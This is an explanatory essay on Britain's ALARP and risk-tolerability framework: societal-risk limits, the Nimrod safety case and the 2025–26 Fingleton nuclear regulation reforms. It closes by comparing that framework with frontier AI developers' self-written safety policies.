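HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Ignorance means not knowing that some factor matters, and HSE addresses it by consulting people from many disciplines and publishing its thinking early enough for others to object. Uncertainty means knowing the factors but being unable to say precisely how likely the harm is or what it would be. The cause may be a lack of data, disagreement among experts about the right model (for example, of how fast a crack grows in a pressure vessel), or a system in which a tiny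 difference at the start leads to a very different result.

When the uncertainty is too great for a normal risk assessment, HSE applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify doing nothing. People can show good reason to fear serious harm by pointing to similar activities known to be dangerous, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation, reviewed by other experts if necessary, of how the harm could happen. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing.

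The analyst then writes credible scenarios for how the hazard could cause harm. Depending on the uncertainty, these range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. For example, if a chemical is suspected of causing cancer, HSE may assume that it does and require very strict controls. Since nobody can test such assumptions, HSE wants them to lean towards safety. HSE admits that scenarios cover less than a full risk assessment, but thinks this may not matter much if the analyst chooses them carefully.

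The result of the cost test can depend mainly on which scenario the analyst chooses. If an accident would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, preventing it over 25 years is worth £500,000, at £2 million a life. If the analyst instead assumes that the accident will happen, preventing it is worth £2 billion, and almost no precaution would be grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for this situation, but says that the bias towards safety should reflect "a proper judgement of the degree of caution needed".

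HSE can sometimes decide without any probability. It wrote in R2P2 that it would not license the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions the nuclear reaction speeds up when the cooling water turns to steam, and can run out of control. An activity can also enter the top band without a calculated risk, as the use of 2-naphthylamine and raw lead glazes did. HSE puts an activity there, and would consider banning it, if control is so difficult that nobody can find reasonable measures they would trust to work, or if nothing can allay public concern.

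## How does the framework treat accidents that could kill many people?

HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year limits the risk to each member of the public, however many people live near the hazard. Suppose a chemical plant stands beside an estate of 1,000 people, and a gas release that would kill them all has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year. Each resident's risk is then 1 in a million a year, at the bottom of the tolerable band, even though one accident could kill everyone on the estate. According to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018), a test of societal risk is usually stricter than a test of individual risk at major chemical sites.

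HSE made a similar point about supermarkets in an appendix to the 1992 edition of its nuclear document. If a supermarket stood on land where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a customer who shopped there for an hour a week would face a risk of about 1 in 17 million. But the shop would be full of people all day, so an accident would be a disaster. When HSE advises planners, it therefore counts shoppers as an equivalent number of houses, with 100 people at peak times counting as 10 houses.

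Even so, O'Donnell (2009) explains in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* that HSE's advice considers how many people a new development would bring but not how many already live around the plant. A town can therefore grow towards a chemical works through a series of separately approved schemes.

### Frequency and number

Analysts usually describe societal risk with a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. For each number of deaths, N, they add up the yearly frequencies of all accidents that would kill N people or more, and call the total F. The table does this for an imaginary plant with four possible accidents. Frequencies are per million years, so 100 means a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year.

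| Deaths in the accident (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 80 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 4,000 |
| All accidents | 1,300 | | 11,000 |

F is 300 for 10 deaths because it also counts the accidents that kill 50 and 200. The curve plots F against N on logarithmic scales. The last column multiplies each accident's frequency by its deaths. The total is an average of 0.011 deaths a year, called the expected deaths or "potential loss of life". The accident that kills 200 people is 50 times rarer than the one that kills one person, but it contributes four times as many expected deaths.

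O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, compared these measures for a project on planning near chemical sites. The largest possible death toll is easy to understand but takes no account of likelihood. Expected deaths are also easy to understand, but the same figure could come from frequent small accidents or from one rare catastrophe. An F-N curve distinguishes between these cases, and analysts generally accept it as the best way to present societal risk.

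### The Canvey Island limit

R2P2 has only one numerical limit for accidents of this kind. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. A plant at this limit would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of such an accident over 40 years. The imaginary plant in the table is within the limit, since its frequency for 50 or more deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year.

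The limit comes from Canvey Island in the Thames, where people live close to several industrial installations. HSE studied the risk to them, and after improvements to the installations, ministers judged that the remaining risk was just tolerable. An official committee on dangerous substances then used that judgement in a 1991 study of how hazardous goods travel by road, rail and sea. So the limit, like HSE's ceiling for workers, started as a description of a danger that some people already faced. Public inquiries and debates in Parliament gave it more public scrutiny than most such numbers, but it is still a judgement about one place.

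In the 1992 appendix on ONR's website, HSE gave the Canvey limit as 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 500 people. The 500 does not look like a misprint, because HSE also placed an accident killing 100 people at 1 in 1,000 a year on the same line, which fits 500 deaths but not 50. R2P2 cites the same Canvey work and the same transport study, yet its limit is ten times stricter. In R2P2, HSE doesn't explain the change.

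HSE restricted the limit to a "single major industrial activity", such as one company's whole chemical site, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It intended the limit for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, and warned that it might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

Because the limit applies to one activity at a time, it doesn't cap the total danger to the country. The transport study tried to address this by dividing the Canvey risk by the tonnage Canvey handled and multiplying by the national tonnage. It suggested that a national risk close to the result deserved special scrutiny, but reached no conclusion on whether any national level was intolerable. For several sites close together, HSE's inspectors set the unacceptable region ten times higher than for a single site. That allows for the number of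 sites, but it gives the people living among them less protection from the total risk.

### From a point to a line

A limit for 50 deaths gives no direct answer for 10 deaths or 500. In its note for inspectors of hazardous installations, HSE filled the gap by drawing a straight line through the one point on the F-N graph, with a slope of minus one. This means that an accident killing ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Multiplying 50 deaths by 1 in 5,000 gives 0.01, so the formula for the line is

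F(N) = 0.01 / N

Inspectors were to treat any risk above the line as unacceptable. HSE drew a second, parallel line 100 times lower and treated risks below it as broadly acceptable. The position of this lower line is an assumption, and in the transport study the equivalent line was 1,000 times below the upper one.

| Deaths in one accident | Upper line, per year | Lower line, per year |
|---|---|---|
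| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The first row looks lax beside the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for a worker because it covers the death of anyone on or near the site, whereas the ceiling covers a particular person. The upper figure in the second row is the R2P2 limit. In the third row, each resident of the estate of 1,000 people has an individual risk on the border of the broadly acceptable band, but the societal risk of 1 in a million a year is ten times the lower line.

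The last row is an arithmetic extrapolation. HSE has published no criterion for an accident that kills a million people, and the graph that Stanley and colleagues reproduce from its guidance stops at 1,000 deaths. Anyone who applies the upper line to a pandemic or to AI, and concludes that the British limit is a chance of 10⁻⁸ a year, is extending a judgement about Canvey Island to an accident with 20,000 times as many deaths.

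There are good reasons to be wary of extending the line that far. Nobody can check an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year against experience, and the line doesn't account for what happens to a society that loses a million people at once. More fundamentally, the line permits some frequency for every number of deaths, so it can't reflect the view, which HSE described in R2P2, that some risks are unacceptable to society because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

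In its 1992 document, HSE set an objective that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen no more than once in 10 million years of reactor operation, so far as reasonably practicable. This was an aim for designers, not a limit, and HSE defined the event by the release rather than by the number of deaths.

### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

Suppose one plant has an accident that kills 100 people, and over the same period 100 other plants each have an accident that kills one. The total number of deaths is the same in both cases. Scale aversion is the view that the single disaster is worse because so many people die together. An analyst can build this view into a calculation by raising the number of deaths in each accident, N, to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the disaster scores 1,000 and the separate accidents score 100 in total.

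HSE once took scale aversion for granted. In guidance attached to the inspectors' note, it said that society is more averse to one accident killing 10 people than to 10 accidents killing one each, and that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect this in all cases.

According to O'Donnell, a 2008 literature review for HSE found little evidence that people are averse to multiple deaths as such. They do react more strongly to dreaded kinds of accident and to accidents that seem to reveal future dangers, and they want more prevention where a company or the government would be to blame. Large accidents often have these features, which may be why the number of deaths seemed to explain the reaction. A second report for HSE found some support for considering scale aversion in the overall decision, but the balance of opinion was against including it in the calculations.

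A moral argument also supports this conclusion. If a regulator spends extra to prevent people from dying together, it has less to spend on people who would die separately, and it saves fewer lives overall. The best reply is that a disaster does harm that a count of deaths leaves out, such as swamping hospitals or destroying a town. But an analyst could try to estimate those harms directly instead of assuming that they grow with some power of the number of deaths.

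The choice of slope matters little near 50 deaths but much more far from that point. If HSE had drawn its line through the same point with a slope of minus two, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 2 million a year, which is 20 times stricter. For a million deaths, it would be 20,000 times stricter.

HSE's line, with its slope of minus one, contains no such adjustment. HSE's later guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, went further and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths rather than on a score that included scale aversion. It put the upper boundary at 75,000, which appears to mean deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year. This matches the upper line, where adding up F for every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000 gives the same figure. By this measure the imaginary plant, at 0.011 deaths a year, is well within the tolerable band.

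Using expected deaths also avoids a flaw in judging plants by whether their F-N curves cross a line. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people, with a frequency of 1 in 4,000 a year, fails the test with an average of 0.0125 deaths a year. Another plant, whose curve stays just under the line from 1 death to 1,000, passes with an average of almost 0.075, six times as many. O'Donnell reports a concern among specialists that F-N curves are poor tools for decisions, though he doesn't consider this a significant disadvantage.

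Expected deaths don't distinguish rare catastrophes from smaller, more frequent accidents with the same average toll. A 1 in 100 million chance a year of killing a million people adds 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that kills one person every century. Most people would probably consider the first risk worse, even if they can't say by how much.

### Trust, outrage and who should weigh them

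HSE uses the broader term societal concern to cover societal risk as well as effects such as "public outcry, political reaction, loss of confidence in the regulator". Concern tends to be greater if children or other vulnerable people are exposed, if some people bear the danger while others benefit, or if the harm would fall on future generations and could not be reversed. *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, a research report published by HSE, called the term "nebulous".

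HSE's example is the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed about 30 people. A public inquiry followed, people questioned the performance of the railway industry and of HSE, and HSE had to spend much more money and staff time on the railways. In R2P2, HSE counts this loss of trust as a separate harm, which could occur even if the existing precautions were very good. That is realistic, but a regulator that counts damage to its own reputation could end up protecting itself.

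According to HSE, the only societal concern a company should include when comparing costs and benefits at a particular site is societal risk. HSE and ministers consider other concerns, such as public outrage, when they design the regulations, and companies must then follow those regulations and the associated guidance. HSE acknowledged that the courts had given no guidance on whether companies must take societal concerns into account. The case for leaving the other concerns to government is that a company is badly placed to judge what is fair to its neighbours and has an interest in the answer. However, the regulator and Parliament may not act until a disaster forces them to.

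Regulations ban people under 18 from certain work in lead smelting and battery making, where exposure could be high. HSE gives this as one of the very few outright bans based on societal concern, and public consultation confirmed that the concern remained. In R2P2, HSE also accepts that the public may reject a risk through the democratic process even when experts think the precautions are adequate.

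Public concern after an accident can change a company's duty even if the physical risk at its site is no greater than before. HSE warned that a precaution that had been grossly disproportionate might no longer be so after a disaster or a public inquiry. Its examples were covering some tanks of liquefied petroleum gas with earth, and giving each offshore platform its own standby vessel instead of a shared one.

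HSE also does not weigh the benefits of a hazardous plant, such as jobs and local business, against its societal risk. O'Donnell says this weighing is outside HSE's remit, which covers risks to people, so the project asked the government department for local communities to advise planners on it.

### The limit that inspectors did not enforce

HSE has enforced reductions in societal risk much less strongly than the graphs suggest. In the withdrawn chemical-site guidance, HSE said its policy was "not to enforce risk reduction for risks which are purely societally based". It said companies should voluntarily adopt measures of low or reasonable cost, and could make larger improvements when old plant reached the end of its life. This policy presumably covered cases like the estate of 1,000 people, where nobody's individual risk is high enough to justify the measure. HSE also changed the label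 on the top region of the graph from "intolerable" to "uncomfortably high", and Stanley and colleagues think the policy was probably the reason.

This is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' note, in which HSE said that a company must adopt a measure if it is reasonably practicable on the basis of either individual or societal risk. The Act does not distinguish between the two. A briefing for HSE's technical advisers, quoted by Stanley and colleagues, suggested that the Act might already require companies to consider societal risk, because an accident at such a site would harm more than one person. A duty still applies when there is a policy of not enforcing it, but a company that knows about the policy has less reason to spend money on complying.

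Using information from operators, HSE estimated the societal risk around all of Britain's roughly 1,400 major chemical sites. According to O'Donnell, about 50 exceeded the R2P2 limit. HSE's *Societal risk seminar* (2009) gives about 55 sites as likely to need new policies, both for nearby development and for on-site safety measures. If 50 sites were each exactly at the limit, an accident at one of them would kill 50 or more people about once a century on average, and these sites were above the limit.

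In 2007 HSE consulted on using societal risk for both purposes, on behalf of several government departments. A large majority of respondents were in favour, and ministers agreed to work on it. HSE ran trials in three local authority areas that contained seven major hazard sites in total, and planned to introduce the new approach in 2010/11 if the other departments agreed. The chemical industry argued that strict criteria could put British companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Stanley and colleagues reported in 2018 that the government had still not decided how to put societal risk into practice, and that there was no agreement to use it in local planning. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance that contained the policy of non-enforcement, so it is unclear whether inspectors would now require a measure because of societal risk alone.

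## Does the duty make people safer, and does it cost too much?

In 1974, accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain, or about 2.9 for every 100,000. The latest rate, for all workers, is 0.37, roughly an eighth of that. The newer rate includes the self-employed, who die at work at about three times the rate of employees, so comparing employees alone would probably show an even larger fall.

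The Act probably caused some of the fall, but these figures can't show how much. Coal mining employed about 250,000 people in 1974, and the last deep mine closed in 2015. Millions of other workers moved from steelworks, docks and factories into offices and shops, where fatal accidents are rare. These changes would have cut the death rate even if no workplace had become safer. Deaths were also falling long before the Act. Accidents in coal mines killed more than 600 people in 1947 and fewer than 100 a year by the early 1970s.

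The year 1974 is also an imperfect starting date for a test of ALARP, because mine owners already had a "reasonably practicable" defence under the 1911 Act, as *Edwards* showed. The 1974 Act extended the duty to nearly every workplace and also created a single national inspectorate, so any effect on deaths could have come from the inspectors rather than the wording of the duty.

Great Britain has some of the lowest rates of workplace injury and death in Europe, according to HSE's *Regulatory proposals for Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and offshore hydrogen production*. But Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden also have low death rates, and their laws don't use Asquith's formula. The American workplace death rate is about 3.5 per 100,000, nearly ten times the British rate, but it includes road accidents and killings at work, which the British rate leaves out. These comparisons suggest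 that a country can have safe workplaces with the British duty, but they don't show that it needs the duty, let alone the word "gross" in Asquith's formula.

### The offshore record

The offshore industry should offer a better test, because its rules changed quickly after Piper Alpha while the companies stayed much the same. Since the safety-case regulations came into force in 1993, no accident on a British platform has killed anything like the 167 people who died on Piper Alpha. But such disasters are rare under any rules. If one happened every 25 years on average, there would still be about a 27 per cent chance of none in the 33 years since 1993.

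The best comparison comes from the American commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. It found that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. American regulators relied more on detailed rules, and the commission wanted them to move closer to the safety case, in which companies argue in advance that their operations are safe. The comparison is decent evidence for that approach but weaker evidence for the British cost test, because the European waters include Norway's, where the regulator has its own rules.

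An accepted safety case doesn't guarantee good maintenance. In 2003 a gas release killed two men inside a leg of Shell's Brent Bravo platform, and a court later fined the company £900,000.

### A safety case that missed the fire

The worst known failure of a British safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over southern Afghanistan, and within minutes the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards the airfield at Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they reached it, killing all 14 people on board.

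*The Nimrod Review*, a government-commissioned investigation by Charles Haddon-Cave QC, concluded in 2009 that fuel had most probably escaped during the refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The duct ran through a bay with no fire detector or extinguisher. Engineers had created the danger in stages by installing the original duct in the 1960s, an extra cooling system in the 1970s and a permanent fitting for in-flight refuelling in the 1980s. Each change made the next one more dangerous, and nobody had recognised the combined effect.

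The Ministry of Defence applied the ALARP test to its aircraft, and between 2001 and 2005 it had a safety case written for the Nimrod that should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. When BAE presented its work as complete in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and it didn't tell the ministry how many hazards remained in either category. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, raised no effective objection. The ministry's Nimrod team then worked through the outstanding hazards and classed the risk of fire from the duct as "tolerable".

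According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. He thought that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230. After the accident the air force stopped using the hot-air ducts in flight, which suggests that at least one precaution would have been fairly cheap. The cost test was never applied, because the team never got as far as a serious list of precautions and nobody had to argue that any of them was grossly disproportionate.

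One accident can't show that the duty generally fails, and the Nimrod case had an unusual weakness. The Ministry of Defence was the operator, the customer and largely its own regulator, so no outsider could refuse permission. But the underlying mistake could happen anywhere. A team that already believes its system is safe can write a long document that sorts every hazard into a band and looks much like the work of a team that really checked. Haddon-Cave wanted operators to write shorter cases themselves, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage writers from starting with the conclusion that the system is safe.

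### The complaint about nuclear power

Sixteen years later, a review with a different purpose made much the same complaint about safety cases. In February 2025 Sir Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, and he later appointed the economist John Fingleton to lead it. Starmer wanted nuclear projects to be faster and cheaper without being less safe. The taskforce's interim report that August described the system as "generally effective in securing safety" (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025). Its final report in November, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and put much of the blame on regulation (Fingleton, 2025).

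He argues that the main problem is a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". An inspector who approves a design may be blamed for an accident but gets no credit for a cheaper power station. The company could object to an unnecessary demand, but the resulting delay often costs more than the extra equipment. Many nuclear companies also face little competition and can pass costs on to customers or taxpayers. So the company installs the equipment. Inspectors of the next project can then cite it as good practice, and the standard rises even though nobody has found a new danger.

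Companies sometimes accept extra delay and expense without an inspector asking them to. One company told Fingleton that it had decided against modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like it. The regulator said that nobody had asked for its view.

The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE wanted to build in Britain, shows how good practice from one reactor can be wrongly applied to another. Its storage pool for spent fuel is on the operating deck, as is normal for this type of reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected to how high the crane would lift heavy loads, citing a limit of 30 centimetres at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives discussed included a second lifting system and a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton thinks some of these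 options would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken a good deal of time and money.

The review contains some striking costs, but most of the large ones have nothing to do with ALARP:

| Example in the review | Cost | Main source of the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fish protection at Hinkley Point C | £700 million | Environmental law |
| Tunnel to protect bats from the HS2 railway | £100 million | Environmental law |
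| Groundwater treatment at Hinkley Point C | About £60 million | Environmental law |
| Earthquake protection at an Atomic Weapons Establishment building | £94 million saved by challenging the demand | Safety duty |
| Crane limit for the Hitachi-GE reactor | Not stated | Safety duty |
| Air filters for the Hitachi-GE reactor | Not stated | Safety duty |

The fish measures include £500 million for special water intakes, and EDF's modelling suggests that the whole package would save 0.083 salmon a year, along with larger numbers of other fish. That may be poor value, but changing the safety duty wouldn't affect those measures. The only sum of money in the safety examples is one that the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved under the existing law, along with nine months. Fingleton doesn't cite the evidence behind his case studies, because he wanted to protect people's privacy and let them speak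 openly. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check whether the examples are typical.

According to Fingleton, the air filters were an expensive change that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year, so the reduction is about 0.0001 mSv. On the standard assumption about radiation, that much extra dose gives a person a 1 in 200 million chance of a fatal cancer. If 10,000 people would each have received it every year for 60 years, preventing those doses would avoid 0.003 deaths, worth £6,000 at £2 million per death. HSE's doubling for cancer and a disproportion factor of 10 would raise the spending limit to £120,000.

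The filters presumably cost more than that, so the company could have refused them under HSE's formula. The cost test therefore didn't produce this result. Either nobody did the calculation, or the filters counted as good practice, which a company must follow however low the calculated risk.

### The dose targets

The review is most concrete about the Basic Safety Objectives, the lower figures that ONR's inspectors use. The Objective for people outside a nuclear site is 0.02 mSv a year from normal operation. HSE puts the top of the broadly acceptable band at a 1 in a million chance of death a year, and radiation specialists assume that each sievert (1,000 mSv) of dose adds a 5 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv.

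This is a very small dose. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from nature and medicine, and someone in Cornwall receives about 8.3 mSv because of radon gas. A single transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv, four times the Objective. International advisers recommend that planners keep the dose to the public from one source below 0.3 mSv, and the Canadian and Japanese nuclear industries typically use a figure between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv.

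The comparison with natural radiation is less persuasive than it looks. On the same assumption about cancer, an average year's dose carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above HSE's ceiling for the public. That doesn't justify a power station exposing its neighbours to an equal dose on top, because a company chooses to build a plant, while people can't avoid most natural radiation.

The history of the targets is more damaging to ONR's position. When the regulator revised its principles in 2006, it lowered the dose Objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, though ONR acknowledges that its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. The industry's success in protecting people therefore led to a stricter benchmark. Defenders reply that nobody has to meet an Objective, which only marks the point where inspectors can stop asking questions. But ONR's principles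 also described the Objectives as reflecting modern standards and expectations, and Fingleton found that both companies and inspectors treated them as targets.

### Proportionate instead of grossly disproportionate

Fingleton proposed that the government, rather than the regulators, should decide what "tolerable" means in nuclear power, arguing that this is a judgement about how society values its benefits and dangers. One of Hinkley Point C's two reactors could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and burning gas also damages people's health. An inspector can't consider these effects when deciding whether a pump needs a backup, but HSE accepted in R2P2 that ministers could properly do so.

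He also wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat risks in the broadly acceptable band as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. Inspectors would have to follow such a direction, but it would not change the 1974 Act, so in principle a court could still find that a cheap precaution in that band had been reasonably practicable.

His most far-reaching proposal was to replace gross disproportion with proportionality, through regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act. He cited confusion in the case law, including Lord Mance's remark in *Baker*. A court would consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, how many people it might harm and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the precaution. It would also consider official policy guidance, and whether the precaution might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place. The Compensation Act 2006, which has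 very similar wording, lets judges consider this last factor in civil negligence claims.

For the chemical plant in the earlier examples, a test of plain proportionality might cut the limit on spending from £100,000 to as little as £10,000. The change could be smaller, because a court would still have to consider the nature of the hazard. The effect on what a company can argue might matter more. At present it has to show that a precaution is clearly not worth its cost, but under the list of factors it could also argue that its project is valuable and that ministers want it built.

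Dropping "gross" from the disproportion test might do little to make new reactors cheaper. Fingleton reports that in practice the disproportion factor is 10 for a plant at the Basic Safety Level but 1 for a plant at the Objective. Designers of new reactors aim for the Objectives, where a factor of 1 is already plain proportionality. The change would matter more at old plants, where the risk is higher, and, if it applied to them, at chemical works and other dangerous sites. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a note by barristers, warns that a new test could have consequences for every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act.

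### What the government accepted

The Chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget. On 26 November Starmer issued a "strategic steer" asking the nuclear sector to modernise and expand. The UK government then published *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, which recommends, among other things, giving people somewhere to get a second opinion when they disagree about a safety demand. (BAT, or "best available techniques", is the equivalent test in environmental law.) *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, quotes a letter in which the government asked everyone to take time and cost "as seriously as if they were in a competitive market".

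The UK government's full response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), came out on 13 March and was more cautious than Fingleton about the legal test. Ministers promised to keep "grossly disproportionate" but define it in legislation for the nuclear industry. They would consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year, while keeping the same protection for workers and the public. The document doesn't inspire much confidence on this point, because it states the test backwards. It has companies taking measures so long as the *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to the cost, whereas Asquith's test is whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As written, the government's version would excuse a company from the measures whose benefits most exceed their costs.

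Ministers also promised an independent expert panel on how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability framework, to report by June 2026. They told it not to revisit the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose. This leaves the panel little room to change the dose target, because if the boundary remains 1 in a million and each sievert still adds a 5 per cent risk, the target is still 0.02 mSv. The panel could only change how inspectors use the target, or define "broadly acceptable" differently for nuclear sites.

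The government's plan to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth may matter more than either of these reforms. It would address Fingleton's complaint that inspectors can't count the harm from not building a reactor. But it would also give a safety regulator a reason to care whether a project goes ahead, and some people had already told Fingleton that they worried about ONR's independence if it reported to a department that promotes nuclear power.

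Progress has been slow. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September 2026 (Wangmo 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late, and the expert panel's report does not seem to have appeared by early December. A different panel, which oversees the reforms as a whole, has started work under Lord Vallance. It meets quarterly and reports to the Prime Minister's office (ONR 2026, *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel*).

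The King's Speech in May promised a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave little detail. 39 Essex Chambers suggested that the Bill might have to provide the legal power for any change to the cost test. In June a minister said only that the Bill would come "when Parliamentary time allows", according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power* (2026). There was no sign of it by early December. Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026) describes a separate energy bill, which ministers introduced on 4 November.

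The official deadline for completing the reforms is still the end of 2027, Bradstock (2026) reported in November in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*. The new Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would settle disputes between regulators, isn't due to be fully working until summer 2028. The Ministry of Defence has gone ahead with the changes it can make without new laws, according to UA.News' *MoD begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*.

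The regulators have also moved faster than Parliament. In September, World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that ONR and the Environment Agency had told ministers how they would speed up licensing. ONR published a policy to remind its inspectors that good practice is a regulatory idea, which the law doesn't prescribe. It also proposed replacing the Objectives with Regulatory Focus Levels, which inspectors would use only to decide when to stop asking questions. This would answer Fingleton's main complaint about the dose targets without changing the law.

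### The test or the way people use it

The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* blames ALARP for Britain's difficulty in building nuclear plants. It argues that ALARP gave regulators no incentive to weigh safety against cost or time, and wants the government to scrap it. It notes that France and Finland built similar reactors for 27 and 53 per cent less than Hinkley Point C. But these are poor examples of efficiency. Neither country uses ALARP, yet the French reactor, at Flamanville, took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original budget.

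The incentive that the Institute describes also has little to do with the wording of the duty. An inspector who fears blame for an accident will be just as cautious if the law says "proportionate". The legal duty also hardly changed between 1974 and 2025, so it is a poor explanation for why Britain finished Sizewell B in that period but no nuclear power station after it. Lower dose targets, the growing body of good practice and the loss of experienced staff are more plausible explanations, and Fingleton mentions all of them.

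Fingleton comes close to saying this himself. He writes that the risk framework "can be highly effective if interpreted and implemented appropriately", and he found that most ALARP assessments in the industry contained no cost-benefit analysis. ONR agrees that some interpretations of the duty, by companies and regulators, have led to disproportionate results, but says the framework allows sensible solutions. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* likewise describes an industry that pushes ALARP to its limit in pursuit of zero risk, because people see the consequences of a nuclear failure as very severe.

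A 2016 study for ONR by Radov and colleagues at the consultancy NERA supports the same conclusion, because they found hardly anyone using an explicit disproportion factor. If people rarely calculate the test, its arithmetic can't cause much waste. Its tone could still do harm, as Radov and colleagues feared, but they had too little cost data to say how often that happened, and Fingleton's unreferenced examples don't show this either.

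The case is stronger against one part of the framework, the rule that good practice is compulsory whatever the calculated risk. In a workshop the rule saves time, because thousands of similar saws need similar guards. In an industry that builds one reactor in 30 years, "good practice" may mean whatever the last project installed, including things added only to avoid an argument. Inspectors who followed HSE's advice on vetting standards would have stopped the ratchet, but the rule makes it easy to start one. Replacing "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate" would leave the rule in place.

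Opponents can object to the change even if they think nuclear regulation works badly. Their strongest argument is that the current weighting towards safety protects people who had no say in the project. They can also question the origin of the taskforce's alternative test, which Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk* describes as "substantively identical" to the one the law firm had submitted. European trade-union researchers had already criticised the existing duty as too lenient when they supported the Commission's case against Britain. Safety engineers would also lose a test that judges have been explaining since 1949, and nobody knows how a court would weigh a "desirable activity" against a neighbour's life.

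Some environmental groups told Fingleton that the current system works well, and that costs are high mainly because developers don't plan early enough for the measures they will need. This is plausible for some projects, but it doesn't explain the crane dispute, where the company had a proven design and international experience to support its case. An inspector delayed the company by relying on a precedent that didn't fit, and the company eventually won because the duty, properly applied, didn't require the change.

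## Are frontier AI developers already under a duty of this kind?

A nuclear operator in Britain has to persuade ONR that a reactor is safe before switching it on, whereas a company that trains a frontier AI model mostly follows a safety policy it wrote itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Most appeared after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

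Companies follow a similar basic design, in which they name a capability that would make a model dangerous, test new models for it, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. The framework then requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft, and against misuse before release. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and treats the results as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to draw more capability out of the same model.

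### How much risk may remain

OpenAI promises not to release a model above the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, by which it means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't explain how small a chance of thousands of deaths would be sufficient, although "minimize" sounds like ALARP. A group of its own leaders judges the safeguards, and senior management can overrule the group. OpenAI can stop adding precautions once its managers are satisfied, even if the next one would be cheap, whereas a British company can refuse a precaution only by showing that it costs far too much.

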